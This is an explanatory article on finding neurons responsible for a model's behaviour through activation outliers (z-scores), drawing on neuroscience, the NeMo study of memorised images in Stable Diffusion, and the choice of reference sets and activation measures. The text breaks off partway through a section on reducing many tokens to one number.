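# Using activation outliers to attribute a model's behaviour to specific neurons, and its pitfalls

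## What an unusual activation can say about a neuron

A neural network consists of many small arithmetic units arranged in layers. Training sets the numbers inside these units without a programmer choosing each one, so it is rarely obvious which units are responsible for a given behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify them. A quick statistical first step is to record how strongly each unit normally responds, then look for units whose response goes far outside that range when the behaviour occurs.

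The method needs little more than recorded activations and an average and measure of spread for each unit, so it scales to very large models. Its results are also easy to over-interpret. An extreme value shows that a unit was unusually active, but not that the unit helped to produce the behaviour or that the behaviour depends on it rather than on many others.

### Neurons and activations

A neuron is a single unit in a neural network layer that outputs one number, its activation, for each input. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy example. A neuron receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the previous layer, multiplies them by its weights (0.34, −0.02 and 1.01) and adds the products to get 0.666. A final function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is 0.666. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activation changes with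 the input.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to that list. Each layer includes a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), where most researchers look for neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so the activation determines how much of that vector the neuron adds. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 14,336 of these neurons in each of 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all.

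The word "activation" can refer to two different quantities. In most current models, an MLP neuron computes two numbers from the same input. It passes one through a non-linear function to get a gate value, then multiplies that value by the other number. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses the gate value alone as the activation, whereas the description by Shone and Dunlap fits the product. When the gate value is large but the other number is near zero, the neuron contributes almost nothing, so the two definitions can flag different neurons.

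Image generators also have neurons. A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and the prompt guides this process through cross-attention layers. Each of these contains a "value" layer that multiplies the encoded prompt by a table of weights. Each output of the value layer is a neuron, with one activation per token of the prompt. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched these value layers for the neurons responsible for reproducing training images. Other image models use convolutional filters, which output a map of numbers, one for each position in the picture. Some researchers call the filter a neuron, while others use the word only for a single position in its map.

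### Measuring how unusual an activation is

Raw activations are hard to compare, because one neuron may range between 0 and 1 and its neighbour between 0 and 40. The z-score puts them on a common scale. It needs a reference set, meaning a collection of inputs chosen as normal, from which the researcher computes each neuron's mean activation and standard deviation. Then:

z = (activation − reference mean) / reference standard deviation

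Suppose a neuron has a reference mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and its activation during the behaviour is 4.5. That is five standard deviations above the mean, so z = 5. A second neuron with the same mean and activation but a standard deviation of 2.5 gets z = 1 and would not be flagged as an outlier. The score measures how far a neuron departs from its own normal range, not how much it adds to the output. A neuron that is highly active on every input will therefore score near zero, even if the behaviour would fail without it.

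The procedure has six steps, illustrated here with a language model's tendency to follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel.

1. Collect inputs that produce the target behaviour, here sentences that break off after "an".
2. Collect a reference set, here sentences that break off after other words.
3. Run the model on both collections and record each neuron's activations.
4. Standardise: compute each neuron's mean and standard deviation from the reference set, and turn its activations during the behaviour into z-scores.
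5. Flag outliers. An activation whose z-score passes a chosen threshold is an activation outlier, and its neuron becomes a flagged neuron, which so far means only a candidate.
6. Test the flagged neurons by changing them. The usual test is ablation: replace the neuron's activation with a fixed value, often zero, and see what happens to the behaviour.

Any screen of this kind makes mistakes, and three terms help describe them. The base rate is the share of inputs on which the target behaviour occurs. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the property sought that the screen still flags. These cases can be inputs or neurons, and the rate is hard to interpret without knowing which. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the property, and it can be low even when the false positive rate is low if the property is rare.

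### The same rule in neuroscience

Researchers counted standard deviations above a baseline in brain recordings before they did so in AI models. The best-known example is *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005), a study of eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The researchers showed the patients about 89 pictures per session, six times each, and counted the electrical spikes from each recorded unit (a single cell, or a few that the electrode could not tell apart). A unit counted as responsive to a picture if its median spike count was at least two and exceeded the baseline mean by more than five standard deviations. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture. One of them fired in response to seven different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston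 and hardly at all to anything else.

The requirement of two spikes mattered because a single spike could pass the five-deviation threshold. The Aniston unit averaged 0.02 spikes at baseline and its threshold was 0.82, so one standard deviation was 0.16 of a spike. A median response of one spike would have been about six standard deviations above baseline. Artificial neurons present the same hazard. If a neuron's activation barely varies across the reference set, the formula divides by a tiny number and even a small change becomes an outlier.

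Quian Quiroga and colleagues also used a baseline instead of a reference set. They compared each unit with its own firing just before a picture appeared, so an outlier meant that the unit responded to the picture at all. An artificial network has no resting activity between inputs, so we have to compare a neuron's activation with its activations on other inputs, and an outlier means that the neuron responds more to some inputs than to others. Neuroscientists use both methods. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* still requires a response five standard deviations above baseline, while *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* scores a picture against the mean and spread of the unit's responses to all the other pictures, which is nearly the AI formula.

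Quian Quiroga and colleagues declined to conclude that the patient had a Jennifer Aniston cell, partly because they had explored only a tiny portion of the possible pictures. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) estimated from 1,425 units that a unit responds to about 0.54% of the things it could respond to. An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so even a unit this selective would respond to between 50 and 150 of them.

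Their figures suggest that testing a neuron on few inputs can be misleading. If a unit responds to 0.54% of things and is tested on 88 pictures, it has about a 38% chance of responding to any of them. Among the units that do respond, nearly four in five will respond to exactly one picture. Each of these would seem to respond to a single object, even though it would also respond to dozens outside the test. The 0.54% estimate rests on assumptions, chiefly that all units are equally selective, and Waydo and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. If the true figure is lower, the problem is smaller but still exists.

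The idea still spread to AI research. Feucht and Bau report that Goh and colleagues found a unit in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, that responds to Spider-Man across different kinds of pictures. They also note that Gabriel Kreiman, a co-author of the 2005 study, has since come to doubt this line of work.

### Accompanying, causing, containing

A flagged neuron can support three claims of very different strength: that its activation accompanies the behaviour, that it helps cause the behaviour, and that the behaviour is located there. The last, a localisation claim, means that the behaviour depends on the flagged neurons and not equally on others.

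Steps 1 to 5 can show only that a neuron's unusual activation accompanies a behaviour, and only relative to the chosen inputs. If the reference set for the "an" example contains no sentences that break off after "a" or "the", a neuron that responds to any article will score as highly as one specific to "an". Neuroscientists who record from freely moving animals constantly face the same problem. A cell tuned to a place can seem to respond to social contact because the animal meets others there. So, as Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) write in *INTENSE*, selectivity "has to be attributed, not only detected".

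Establishing causation requires step 6, and there is direct evidence that the earlier steps are a weak substitute for it. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of picking important neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they took the five top-scoring neurons in every layer, grouped neurons that often appeared together, and ablated the groups. They counted a group as explaining a prompt if removing it changed the model's prediction, and if keeping it while switching off the other MLP neurons in the same layers preserved the prediction.

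| How neurons were scored | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Groups with shuffled members | 2.91% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Raw activation × gradient | 9.94% |

The gradient estimates how much a small change in the neuron would shift the prediction. Standardising did little harm when the gradient was included, but without the gradient, picking the most unusual neurons did no better than shuffling. This suggests that an extreme activation alone is poor evidence that a neuron matters. It does not show that a targeted screen is useless, because the search used general text, with no target behaviour and no contrasting reference set.

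Localisation requires still more evidence, because it is partly a claim about neurons that the screen did not flag, and step 6 cannot test that claim if it covers only the flagged ones. Ablating neurons one at a time is not enough either, because it can miss every neuron in a group that matters jointly. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons that together promote vowel-initial words after "an". They switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers and measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, on a scale where zero means no change. The figure was 0.06 with all six neurons in place, 0.06 to 0.07 with any one removed, and 4.56 with all six removed.

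Even a successful ablation may show only that a neuron is one step in producing the behaviour. Hintersdorf and colleagues themselves hold that their flagged neurons trigger the copying of an image, which other parts of the network then carry out. *Finding DoRI* (2025) disputes that such memories are stored locally at all. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the general point that an experiment can identify a real causal pathway and leave others undiscovered.

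### Neurons with several jobs

According to the survey, a "blue" neuron would also have to meet two conditions. Its activation must be large whenever the word "blue" occurs and near zero otherwise, and changing its activation must push the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons fail the "near zero otherwise" requirement because they are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated things. A much-cited example in an image classifier responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

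Polysemanticity interferes with the screen. For example, the earlier neuron with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 might also respond, at around 6, to something unrelated. If the reference set contains no examples of that other thing, an activation of 4.5 scores 5 and the neuron looks dedicated to the target behaviour. If such examples make up a tenth of the reference set, the mean rises to 2.4 and the standard deviation to 1.3, so the same activation scores only 1.6 and the screen misses the neuron.

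Localisation is harder still when a neuron has several functions, because ablating it disturbs the others as well. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, selected the 30% of units in the language model GPT-2 that were most active for each class of text. On a dataset with two classes, the two selections overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% for random selections of that size. On a dataset of emotions, zeroing the units selected for one emotion cut accuracy on that emotion by 59 to 88 percentage points and accuracy on the others by 1 to 30 points. These "neurons" are components of the model's running state rather than MLP neurons, and 30% is a very broad selection, so the figures probably overstate the problem for a short list of outliers.

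In late 2026, researchers began to dispute how polysemantic MLP neurons are. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers the working hypothesis that researchers misread the classic examples and that most neurons are understandable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons have concise descriptions and predictable activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for interpreting a neuron in context, but it helps an outlier screen less, because the screen works from activations and a neuron that does one job at a time can still do different jobs on different inputs. In one of their examples, a neuron adds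 the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

Even a readable neuron may be only one of many that produce a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, needed only about a hundred MLP neurons to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost intact, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Ten flagged neurons are therefore a much smaller share of what the largest model uses on any one token than of what the smallest uses.

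## A complete example: neurons behind memorised images

Hintersdorf and colleagues went through every step of the procedure in their search for the neurons that make an image generator copy its training data. Their method, NeMo, takes one prompt at a time and returns a list of neurons whose ablation should stop the copying. In 2024 they concluded that a few neurons, and often only one, memorise a given image. *Finding DoRI* has since challenged that conclusion by showing that the images remain in the model after the ablation. The search is still the fullest worked example of an outlier screen followed by a causal test, and its published figures show how much each part contributed.

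### The behaviour and the layers searched

Stable Diffusion v1.4 is an open text-to-image model trained on captioned pictures from the web. The same prompt normally gives a different picture each time, because each run starts from different random noise, set by a number called the seed. For some captions, however, the model produces a near-copy of the same training image whatever the seed. Researchers call this memorisation, and it matters because training images may be private or under copyright. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) shows several such captions, including "Anna Kendrick is Writing a Collection of Funny, Personal Essays".

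Hintersdorf and colleagues used 500 captions that earlier researchers had identified as memorised. For each caption, they generated ten images and compared them with the original using SSCD, a model built to detect copied images. Its similarity score is close to 1 for a copy and close to 0 for an unrelated image. They classed a prompt as verbatim if the highest of its ten scores was above 0.7. They classed the rest as template prompts, for which the generated images typically repeat a layout or an object from the original but vary details such as the pattern on a phone case. *Finding DoRI* counts 112 verbatim and 388 template prompts.

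Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, found that some of the 500 prompts reproduce an image only with particular seeds, some give badly degraded pictures, and some match a training image other than the intended one. Most of these prompts are probably in the template group, which includes everything that fell below 0.7, so the verbatim results are more reliable.

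The model encodes each prompt as 77 vectors, one per token, and fills any unused positions with padding. Besides the values, each cross-attention layer computes keys from these vectors and queries from the unfinished picture, and combines all three:

output = softmax(queries × keys / √d) × values

Here d is the number of entries in a key vector, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The keys help determine how much each token affects each part of the picture, and the values are the information passed from the tokens. Zeroing a neuron in a value layer removes one piece of information from the prompt without changing the other value neurons. A neuron in a key layer is harder to isolate, because its effect on the weights depends on all the other neurons in the layer.

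Hintersdorf and colleagues checked this choice by ablating whole layers on 100 of the prompts. Of the 16 value layers, the first and seventh had the largest effect on copying, and the last nine had hardly any. Ablating certain key layers also reduced copying, but the pictures often stopped matching the prompt. Switching off half the neurons in a convolutional layer either left the copy intact or damaged the picture. The team therefore limited the outlier screen to the first seven value layers, which contain 5,760 neurons in total.

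### A quick measure of copying

A finished image takes 50 denoising steps, which is too slow if the search has to test hundreds of sets of neurons. NeMo uses only the first step. The model receives pure noise and predicts the noise it should remove, and the method subtracts one from the other:

difference = predicted noise − starting noise

For a memorised prompt, this difference already shows a rough outline of the final picture and looks much the same for every seed, whereas for an ordinary prompt it has no clear structure and changes with the seed. Hintersdorf and colleagues compute the difference for ten seeds and compare the results in pairs using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of the pixels in two images. They take the highest similarity as the memorisation score.

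To get a baseline, they computed the score for 50,000 prompts that were not memorised. The mean was 0.358 and the standard deviation 0.070. They set the threshold one standard deviation above the mean, at 0.428, and treated a prompt as no longer memorised once its score fell below that.

The score detects memorised prompts well. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 87.6% of the memorised prompts and 98.2% of the verbatim ones. But a threshold one standard deviation above the mean is much less strict, and NeMo also returned neurons for 58 of 500 non-memorised prompts.

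### The search, step by step

For each memorised prompt, NeMo does the following.

1. Take the absolute value of each neuron's activation on every token and average over the tokens.
2. Turn that average into a z-score, with non-memorised prompts as the reference set.
3. Ablate every neuron whose z-score is above 5 or below −5, and compute the memorisation score again.
4. If the score is still above 0.428, lower the z-score threshold by 0.25 and also add the most active neuron in each layer, whatever its z-score. Repeat, lowering the threshold by another 0.25 and adding one more highly active neuron per layer each time, until the score falls below 0.428.
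5. Switch the flagged neurons in one layer back on while keeping the others off. If the score stays below 0.428, drop that layer's neurons from the list. Do this for each layer.
6. Do the same for each remaining neuron individually.

Step 1 takes the absolute value so that positive and negative activations don't cancel. Without this, a neuron with an activation of 3 on half the tokens and −3 on the other half would average zero and look inactive.

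The average covers padding as well as words. An average over the words alone would have left out the positions that matter most for copying. Kim and No report that all known memorised prompts have fewer than 40 tokens, so more than 30 of the 77 positions hold near-copies of the vector that marks the end of the text. When they blanked out the vectors for the prompt's own words, the model still produced a similar picture, with an SSCD similarity of 0.42 to its normal output. The similarity was 0.04 when they instead blanked out the end marker and padding.

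Suppose a neuron has a reference mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and its average activation on a memorised prompt is 0.9. Its z-score is 4, so the screen doesn't flag it as the threshold drops from 5 to 4 in steps of 0.25, but does in the sixth round, at 3.75. By then step 4 has also added the five most active neurons in each of seven layers, up to 35 in all. Some of these may not be outliers. For example, a neuron with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 could reach an activation of 6 with a z-score of only 1.5. Hintersdorf and colleagues added this rule because a neuron that varies widely on ordinary prompts can also take part in memorisation, and the z-score tends to miss it.

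The paper's pseudocode differs from this description. It flags only unusually high z-scores, and it ends the search if the threshold reaches a set minimum. More importantly, it compares the ablated model's first step with the intact model's first step, whereas the text compares the ablated model's first steps across seeds. The pseudocode therefore stops when the pictures no longer resemble the original output, rather than when they begin to vary. This could also happen if the ablation spoiled the pictures, but the finished images make that unlikely, since they varied between seeds and still matched their prompts about as well as before.

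### What the ablations did

NeMo returned a median of 4 neurons for verbatim prompts and 21 for template prompts. Hintersdorf and colleagues then generated full images with new seeds, so the test did not just reuse the score that guided the search. The median similarities for verbatim prompts were as follows.

| Change to the model or prompt | Similarity to the training image | Similarity between images from different seeds |
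|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Random neurons ablated | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| NeMo's neurons ablated | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Four random tokens added to the prompt | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The random neurons came from the same layers as NeMo's and were equal in number, so the result can't be explained by the number of neurons ablated or their layers. It is less clear that NeMo's neurons matter more than other highly active ones, because most randomly chosen neurons would have had ordinary activations on the prompt.

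The effect also grew as the activations of NeMo's neurons were reduced. Multiplying them by 0.75 left the similarity at 0.79, halving them brought it to 0.62, and cutting them to a quarter brought it to 0.20. This is good evidence that the neurons help to cause the copying. But the last row of the table shows that four meaningless tokens stopped the copying just as well, so memorised output is easy to disrupt, and a neuron can be necessary for it without storing anything about the image.

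Later tests found a weaker effect. In a rerun in *Finding DoRI*, which shares several authors with the NeMo paper, ablation lowered verbatim similarity from 0.90 to 0.33, and 20% of the images still appeared in at least one of ten attempts. On a later model, Stable Diffusion v2.0, similarity fell from 0.77 to 0.23, and 6% of the images still appeared. The neurons NeMo identifies clearly contribute to copying in both models, but ablating them does not reliably prevent it, even when the prompt is the original caption.

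The effect on template prompts is harder to judge. SSCD compares whole pictures and these prompts copy only parts, so their median similarity to the training image was only 0.04 before the ablation and 0.05 after it. Hintersdorf and colleagues also compared images generated with and without the ablation, and found a similarity of 0.05, against 0.997 when they ablated random neurons. The pictures therefore changed a great deal, but the copied parts may have remained. *Finding DoRI* reports separate scores for foreground and background. The share of template prompts with a copied foreground fell from 14% to zero, which is some evidence that the copied parts had gone. For a few prompts, mostly template ones, NeMo returned more than 100 neurons, and ablating them still did not end the copying.

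Ablating these neurons did little damage to images generated from other prompts. Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off up to 750 of them at once and generated images for captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They measured quality mainly with FID and KID, which compare the statistics of generated and real images, and found no significant loss. *Finding DoRI* reports slightly less favourable results. Ablating all the neurons found for verbatim prompts changed quality little, raising FID from 14.4 to 15.2 (lower is better). Ablating the much larger set found for template prompts caused a clearer loss in FID, which rose to 19.0, although KID improved slightly.

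### A threshold that moves until the copying stops

NeMo starts with neurons whose z-scores are above 5. If ablating them does not stop the copying, NeMo lowers the threshold and adds more neurons until the memorisation score is low enough. The z-score therefore sets the order in which most neurons are added, but not how many. So finding a set of neurons for a memorised prompt is weak evidence that outliers are special. Almost any ranking would eventually include enough neurons to break the copying, provided that the copying depends on these layers at all.

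Before refinement, the threshold can fall low enough to produce long lists. Without steps 5 and 6, the medians are 26.5 neurons for verbatim prompts and 674.5 (about 12% of all the neurons searched) for template prompts. If z-scores followed a normal distribution, a screen would have to flag everything beyond about 1.6 standard deviations to collect that many. Real activations don't follow a normal distribution, and step 4 also adds highly active neurons, but it is still hard to call 12% of the neurons outliers.

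Most of these neurons were also unnecessary. Going by the medians, refinement removed about 85% of the flagged neurons for verbatim prompts and 97% for template prompts. The result was striking because the final lists were so short, and that was mainly due to repeated causal testing. The outlier screen made this testing practical by reducing the number of neurons to check. The whole search took about 15 seconds for a typical verbatim prompt.

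Hintersdorf and colleagues also varied the settings, which shows how much the number of neurons depends on them.

| Setting | Median neurons, verbatim | Median neurons, template | Verbatim similarity after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (score below 0.428) | 4 | 21 | 0.09 |
| Stricter target (score below 0.288) | 10.5 | 32 | 0.08 |
| Looser target (score below 0.498) | 3 | 7 | 0.10 |
| No refinement | 26.5 | 674.5 | 0.07 |
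| No highly active neurons added | 11 | 30 | 0.11 |

The looser target reduces the template median from 21 neurons to 7, with almost no change in how well the ablation works on verbatim prompts. The figure of 21 therefore describes the smallest set this search found under the stricter stopping rule, not how widely the model spreads a memorised image.

The last row is the most relevant to the z-score. When Hintersdorf and colleagues relied on outliers alone, NeMo needed more neurons and changed the images less. For template prompts, the similarity between images generated with and without the ablation was 0.41, compared with 0.05 when they included the highly active neurons. So some of the neurons that mattered were strongly active but not unusual enough for the screen to flag early. A fair test of the z-score would be to repeat the search with neurons ranked in other ways, such as by raw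 activation alone, and compare the resulting sets.

### What refinement can drop

Refinement keeps a neuron only if the copying returns when that neuron is switched back on and the other listed neurons stay off. This is a sensible way to find a small set to ablate, but it can miss other neurons that contribute to the copying.

Suppose neurons A and B are both needed to copy an image. With both active, the memorisation score is 0.90, and ablating either one lowers it to 0.40. The initial search flags both. Refinement then switches A back on while B stays off. The score is 0.40, below the threshold of 0.428, so refinement removes A from the list. When refinement switches B back on, no neurons are off, so the score returns to 0.90 and B stays on the list. The final list contains only B, although the two neurons are equally important. If refinement had tested B first, the list would have contained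 only A.

So "one neuron is responsible" can mean that ablating one neuron is enough, even though ablating any of several others would have worked equally well. Hintersdorf and colleagues found a single neuron each for 28 verbatim prompts, a quarter of the total, and five or fewer for two-thirds of them. These figures count the ablations needed to interrupt the copying, and the number of neurons that take part in it could be much larger.

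NeMo's pseudocode tests the layers from first to last, so it tests the first value layer while the flagged neurons in all the later layers are still off. If switching off those later neurons had been enough to stop the copying, the first layer would have dropped out. Yet most of the neurons found for verbatim prompts are in that layer, so the testing order does not explain its importance. In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result with a different method, which used attention heads, the parallel groups into which a cross-attention layer divides its calculations. In each of the first four layers, they suppressed the three heads whose attention changed most when they added the prompt. This reduced copying substantially, while suppressing the three least affected heads did almost nothing.

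A layer's absence from NeMo's results is much harder to interpret. According to *Finding DoRI*, NeMo selected no neurons in the seventh value layer for verbatim prompts, even though Hintersdorf and colleagues had found that ablating this whole layer was one of the two most effective ways to reduce copying. One explanation is that refinement discarded the layer's neurons because ablating those in the first layer was already enough. Another is that the layer's effect is spread over so many neurons that none stood out. The published lists don't show which explanation is right.

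### Neurons 25 and 221

Some neurons turned up for many prompts. Two in the first value layer, numbers 25 and 221, together account for 17% of the verbatim prompts, or about 19 images. Hintersdorf and colleagues associate neuron 25 with pictures of people and neuron 221 with podcast covers, though in one figure caption they describe the prompts for neuron 221 as depicting people too. In the third value layer, neurons 507 and 517 recur for template prompts that describe iPhone cases. Ablating either neuron 25 or neuron 221 alone stopped the model from copying several images. The 28 prompts with a single neuron may therefore involve fewer than 28 different neurons.

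This pattern makes more sense if the neurons encode subject matter than if each one stores an image. Suppose neuron 221 helps signal that the prompt concerns a podcast cover. The model may need that signal, along with other information, to reproduce any of the podcast covers it has memorised. Removing the neuron would then prevent several copies, even if it contained nothing specific to any of them. This role would also explain the high z-scores if the reference set contains few podcast prompts.

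There is some evidence against this explanation. After ablation, the pictures matched their prompts almost as well as before, with a median score of 0.31 compared with 0.32, so the model could still depict the subject. But other neurons may supply enough of the same information to produce a podcast cover, though not enough to reproduce a particular one. The quality tests can't rule this out for neuron 221 either, because photographs of everyday scenes include many people but few podcast covers.

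Chavhan and colleagues found broader overlap in other layers of Stable Diffusion. They took ten groups of ten memorised prompts and selected the most important individual weights for each group, about 1% of those in the layers they studied. The selections overlapped heavily, and removing the weights found with one group reduced copying for prompts outside it. They concluded that memorised images share a region of the model. However, they chose the weights by comparing memorised prompts with an empty prompt, so a weight that responds to almost any caption could also appear in every group.

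A more direct test for neuron 221 would use podcast-cover prompts that the model has not memorised. If the neuron's activation is just as high on those, its z-score reflects the prompt's subject rather than copying. If the activation is high only on the memorised prompts, there is a much stronger case that 221 is a memorisation neuron.

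## Choosing the inputs and recording the activations

A z-score measures how far a neuron's activation is from its average on a reference set, which the researcher chooses. If the reference set for neuron 221 were changed to podcast covers that the model has not memorised, the same activation could get a very different score. A neuron also has a separate activation for every token, so the researcher has to choose which number to use for each input. Either choice can change which neurons the screen flags.

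### What counts as normal

The reference set can be a broad sample, such as random web pages, or a matched set that resembles the behaviour examples in topic, length and format. A broad sample is easy to collect and works for many behaviours, but it differs from the behaviour examples in many ways, so the screen will flag neurons that respond to any of those differences.

Suppose a researcher wants to find neurons that respond to false statements about medicine. Neuron A responds to medical vocabulary, with an activation of about 3 on medical text and 0.1 on everything else. Neuron B responds to false statements on any subject. If 2% of the web text is medical, the scores might look like this:

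| Neuron | Activation on false medical statements | Web text: mean (SD) | z-score | True medical statements: mean (SD) | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (medical words) | 3.0 | 0.16 (0.5) | 5.7 | 3.0 (0.3) | 0 |
| B (false statements) | 1.7 | 0.5 (0.5) | 2.4 | 0.5 (0.2) | 6.0 |

With a threshold of 5, using web text flags the topic neuron and misses the one the researcher wanted. Using true medical statements gives the opposite result, because they remove the difference in topic and neuron B varies less across statements that are short and similar in form.

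Matching on topic may not be enough. If the false statements include "Insulin raises blood sugar" and the true ones include "Insulin lowers blood sugar", a neuron that responds to the word "raises" could pass the threshold. Adding "Glucagon raises blood sugar", which is true, and "Glucagon lowers blood sugar", which is false, makes each verb appear equally often in true and false statements.

However, a matched set cancels out anything the two sets share, so it will miss neuron A even if the model needs that neuron to detect medical errors. It also can't show what else neuron B responds to. It is sensible to flag neurons with the matched set first, then record their activations on a broad sample to see where else they are active.

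### Controls that differ in one respect

Neuroscientists have long identified brain areas involved in language by looking for those that respond more to sentences than to lists of invented words, which serve as matched controls. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to language models in *The LLM Language Network*, using 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 lists of twelve invented words from a brain-imaging experiment. They treated each entry in the residual stream after each layer as a unit, which gives 131,072 units in Llama-3-8B. They compared each unit's activations on the two sets with a Welch t-test, which divides the difference between two means by its estimated uncertainty, and selected the 1% of units that scored highest for sentences over invented words.

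Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Ablating the selected units changed the continuation to "of An O of An O of", but ablating an equal number of random units left it unchanged. Across ten models, ablating the selected 0.125% of units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while ablating random units made little difference.

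It is less clear what the selected units respond to. Sentences have grammar, meaning and familiar words, which lists of non-words lack. The two may also differ in token count even when they have the same number of words, since models usually split an invented word into several tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues checked some alternatives with new inputs, including scrambled real words and grammatical sentences built from non-words. The units responded most to ordinary sentences, and less to arithmetic and computer code. These results support a link with language in general, but not with any particular part of it.

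Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used a much closer control. Their inputs were pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. They selected the top 1% of units using each half of the pairs separately, and the two selections overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on new pairs by an average of 7.6%, compared with 1.7% for random units. The average drop ranged from 0.8% in DeepSeek to 20.9% in Gemma. These units are more likely to be involved in a specific piece of grammar, though in some models they evidently contribute little to it.

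The most direct evidence on how much controls matter comes from research on the human brain. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, studied 260 visual concepts, such as surfing, text and human hands. Their method, BrainTRACE, looks for small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels, that respond to a concept. It uses three kinds of image:

- images that show the concept;
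- near misses, which show something related, such as a beach or a man fishing when the concept is surfing;
- edited images, which keep the original scene but remove or replace the concept, for example by painting shapes over the text on a sign.

A model trained on brain scans predicts each voxel's response to each image. BrainTRACE then computes a specificity score for each voxel, which has two parts. The first is the average response to the concept minus the average response to the ten near misses that activate the voxel most. The second compares the response to each original image with the strongest response to any of its edits. The region's score is the average of its voxels' scores.

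Golbari and colleagues call a region a false positive if it responds strongly to the concept but has a negative specificity score on images not used to select it. An earlier method selected regions only for strong responses, and 73.4% of the regions it found were false positives. Its region for surfing, for instance, probably responded to water, people or body posture. When the researchers selected regions by specificity instead, false positives fell to 23%, and the share of concepts with a region that passed this test rose from 26.6% to 38.7%.

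These percentages are shares of all 260 concepts, not false positive rates in the usual sense. The new method reported no region for the remaining 38%. Among the regions each method reported, precision rose from about 27% to 63%. Part of this improvement arises because BrainTRACE selects regions with the same kind of score that it later uses to judge them. The test is also strict, since a region that responds twice as strongly to surfing as to a typical near miss still fails if ten unusual near misses activate it more.

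The figures come from one person's predicted brain responses, so they don't give an error rate for AI models, but measured scans support the general result. Across four people and each method's top 50 concepts, the part of the specificity score based on near misses was 0.71 for BrainTRACE and 0.27 for the earlier method, while responses to the concepts themselves were similar. Most of the remaining false positives involved broad properties such as sky, reflections and lighting contrast, for which the image generator often failed to produce a near miss that lacked the property.

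Researchers also need to hold back some inputs to test the neurons they pick. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for single MLP neurons that respond to a concept, and measured the gap between a neuron's activations on inputs with and without it. In a representative model, the gap was about 6 standard deviations on the inputs they used to pick the neurons, but only about 2 on new inputs. With hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from, some will match accidental features of any small set of inputs.

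### Which number to record

Recording a neuron's total before its non-linear function can be misleading. Suppose the total has a reference mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and rises to −2 during the behaviour, which gives a z-score of 8. But both totals are negative, so the function turns them into zero or a value near zero, and the neuron adds almost nothing to the output in either case. Wu and colleagues avoid this by recording the value after the function, as it enters the MLP's last weight matrix. In models with a gate, that value is the product of the neuron's two numbers.

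That product can be negative, so the researcher has to decide whether to keep the sign. Hintersdorf et al. and Kryvosheieva et al. both use absolute values. But a neuron with an activation of 2 on true statements and −2 on false ones then looks the same on both, even though it pushes the output in opposite directions. Running the screen on signed values too is worthwhile if the behaviour might reverse the sign of a neuron's activation.

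The largest choice is how to reduce many tokens to one number. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes three common methods: take the activation on the last token, the mean over all tokens, or the maximum. They can disagree completely on an input of four tokens:

| Activations on the four tokens | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 9, 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
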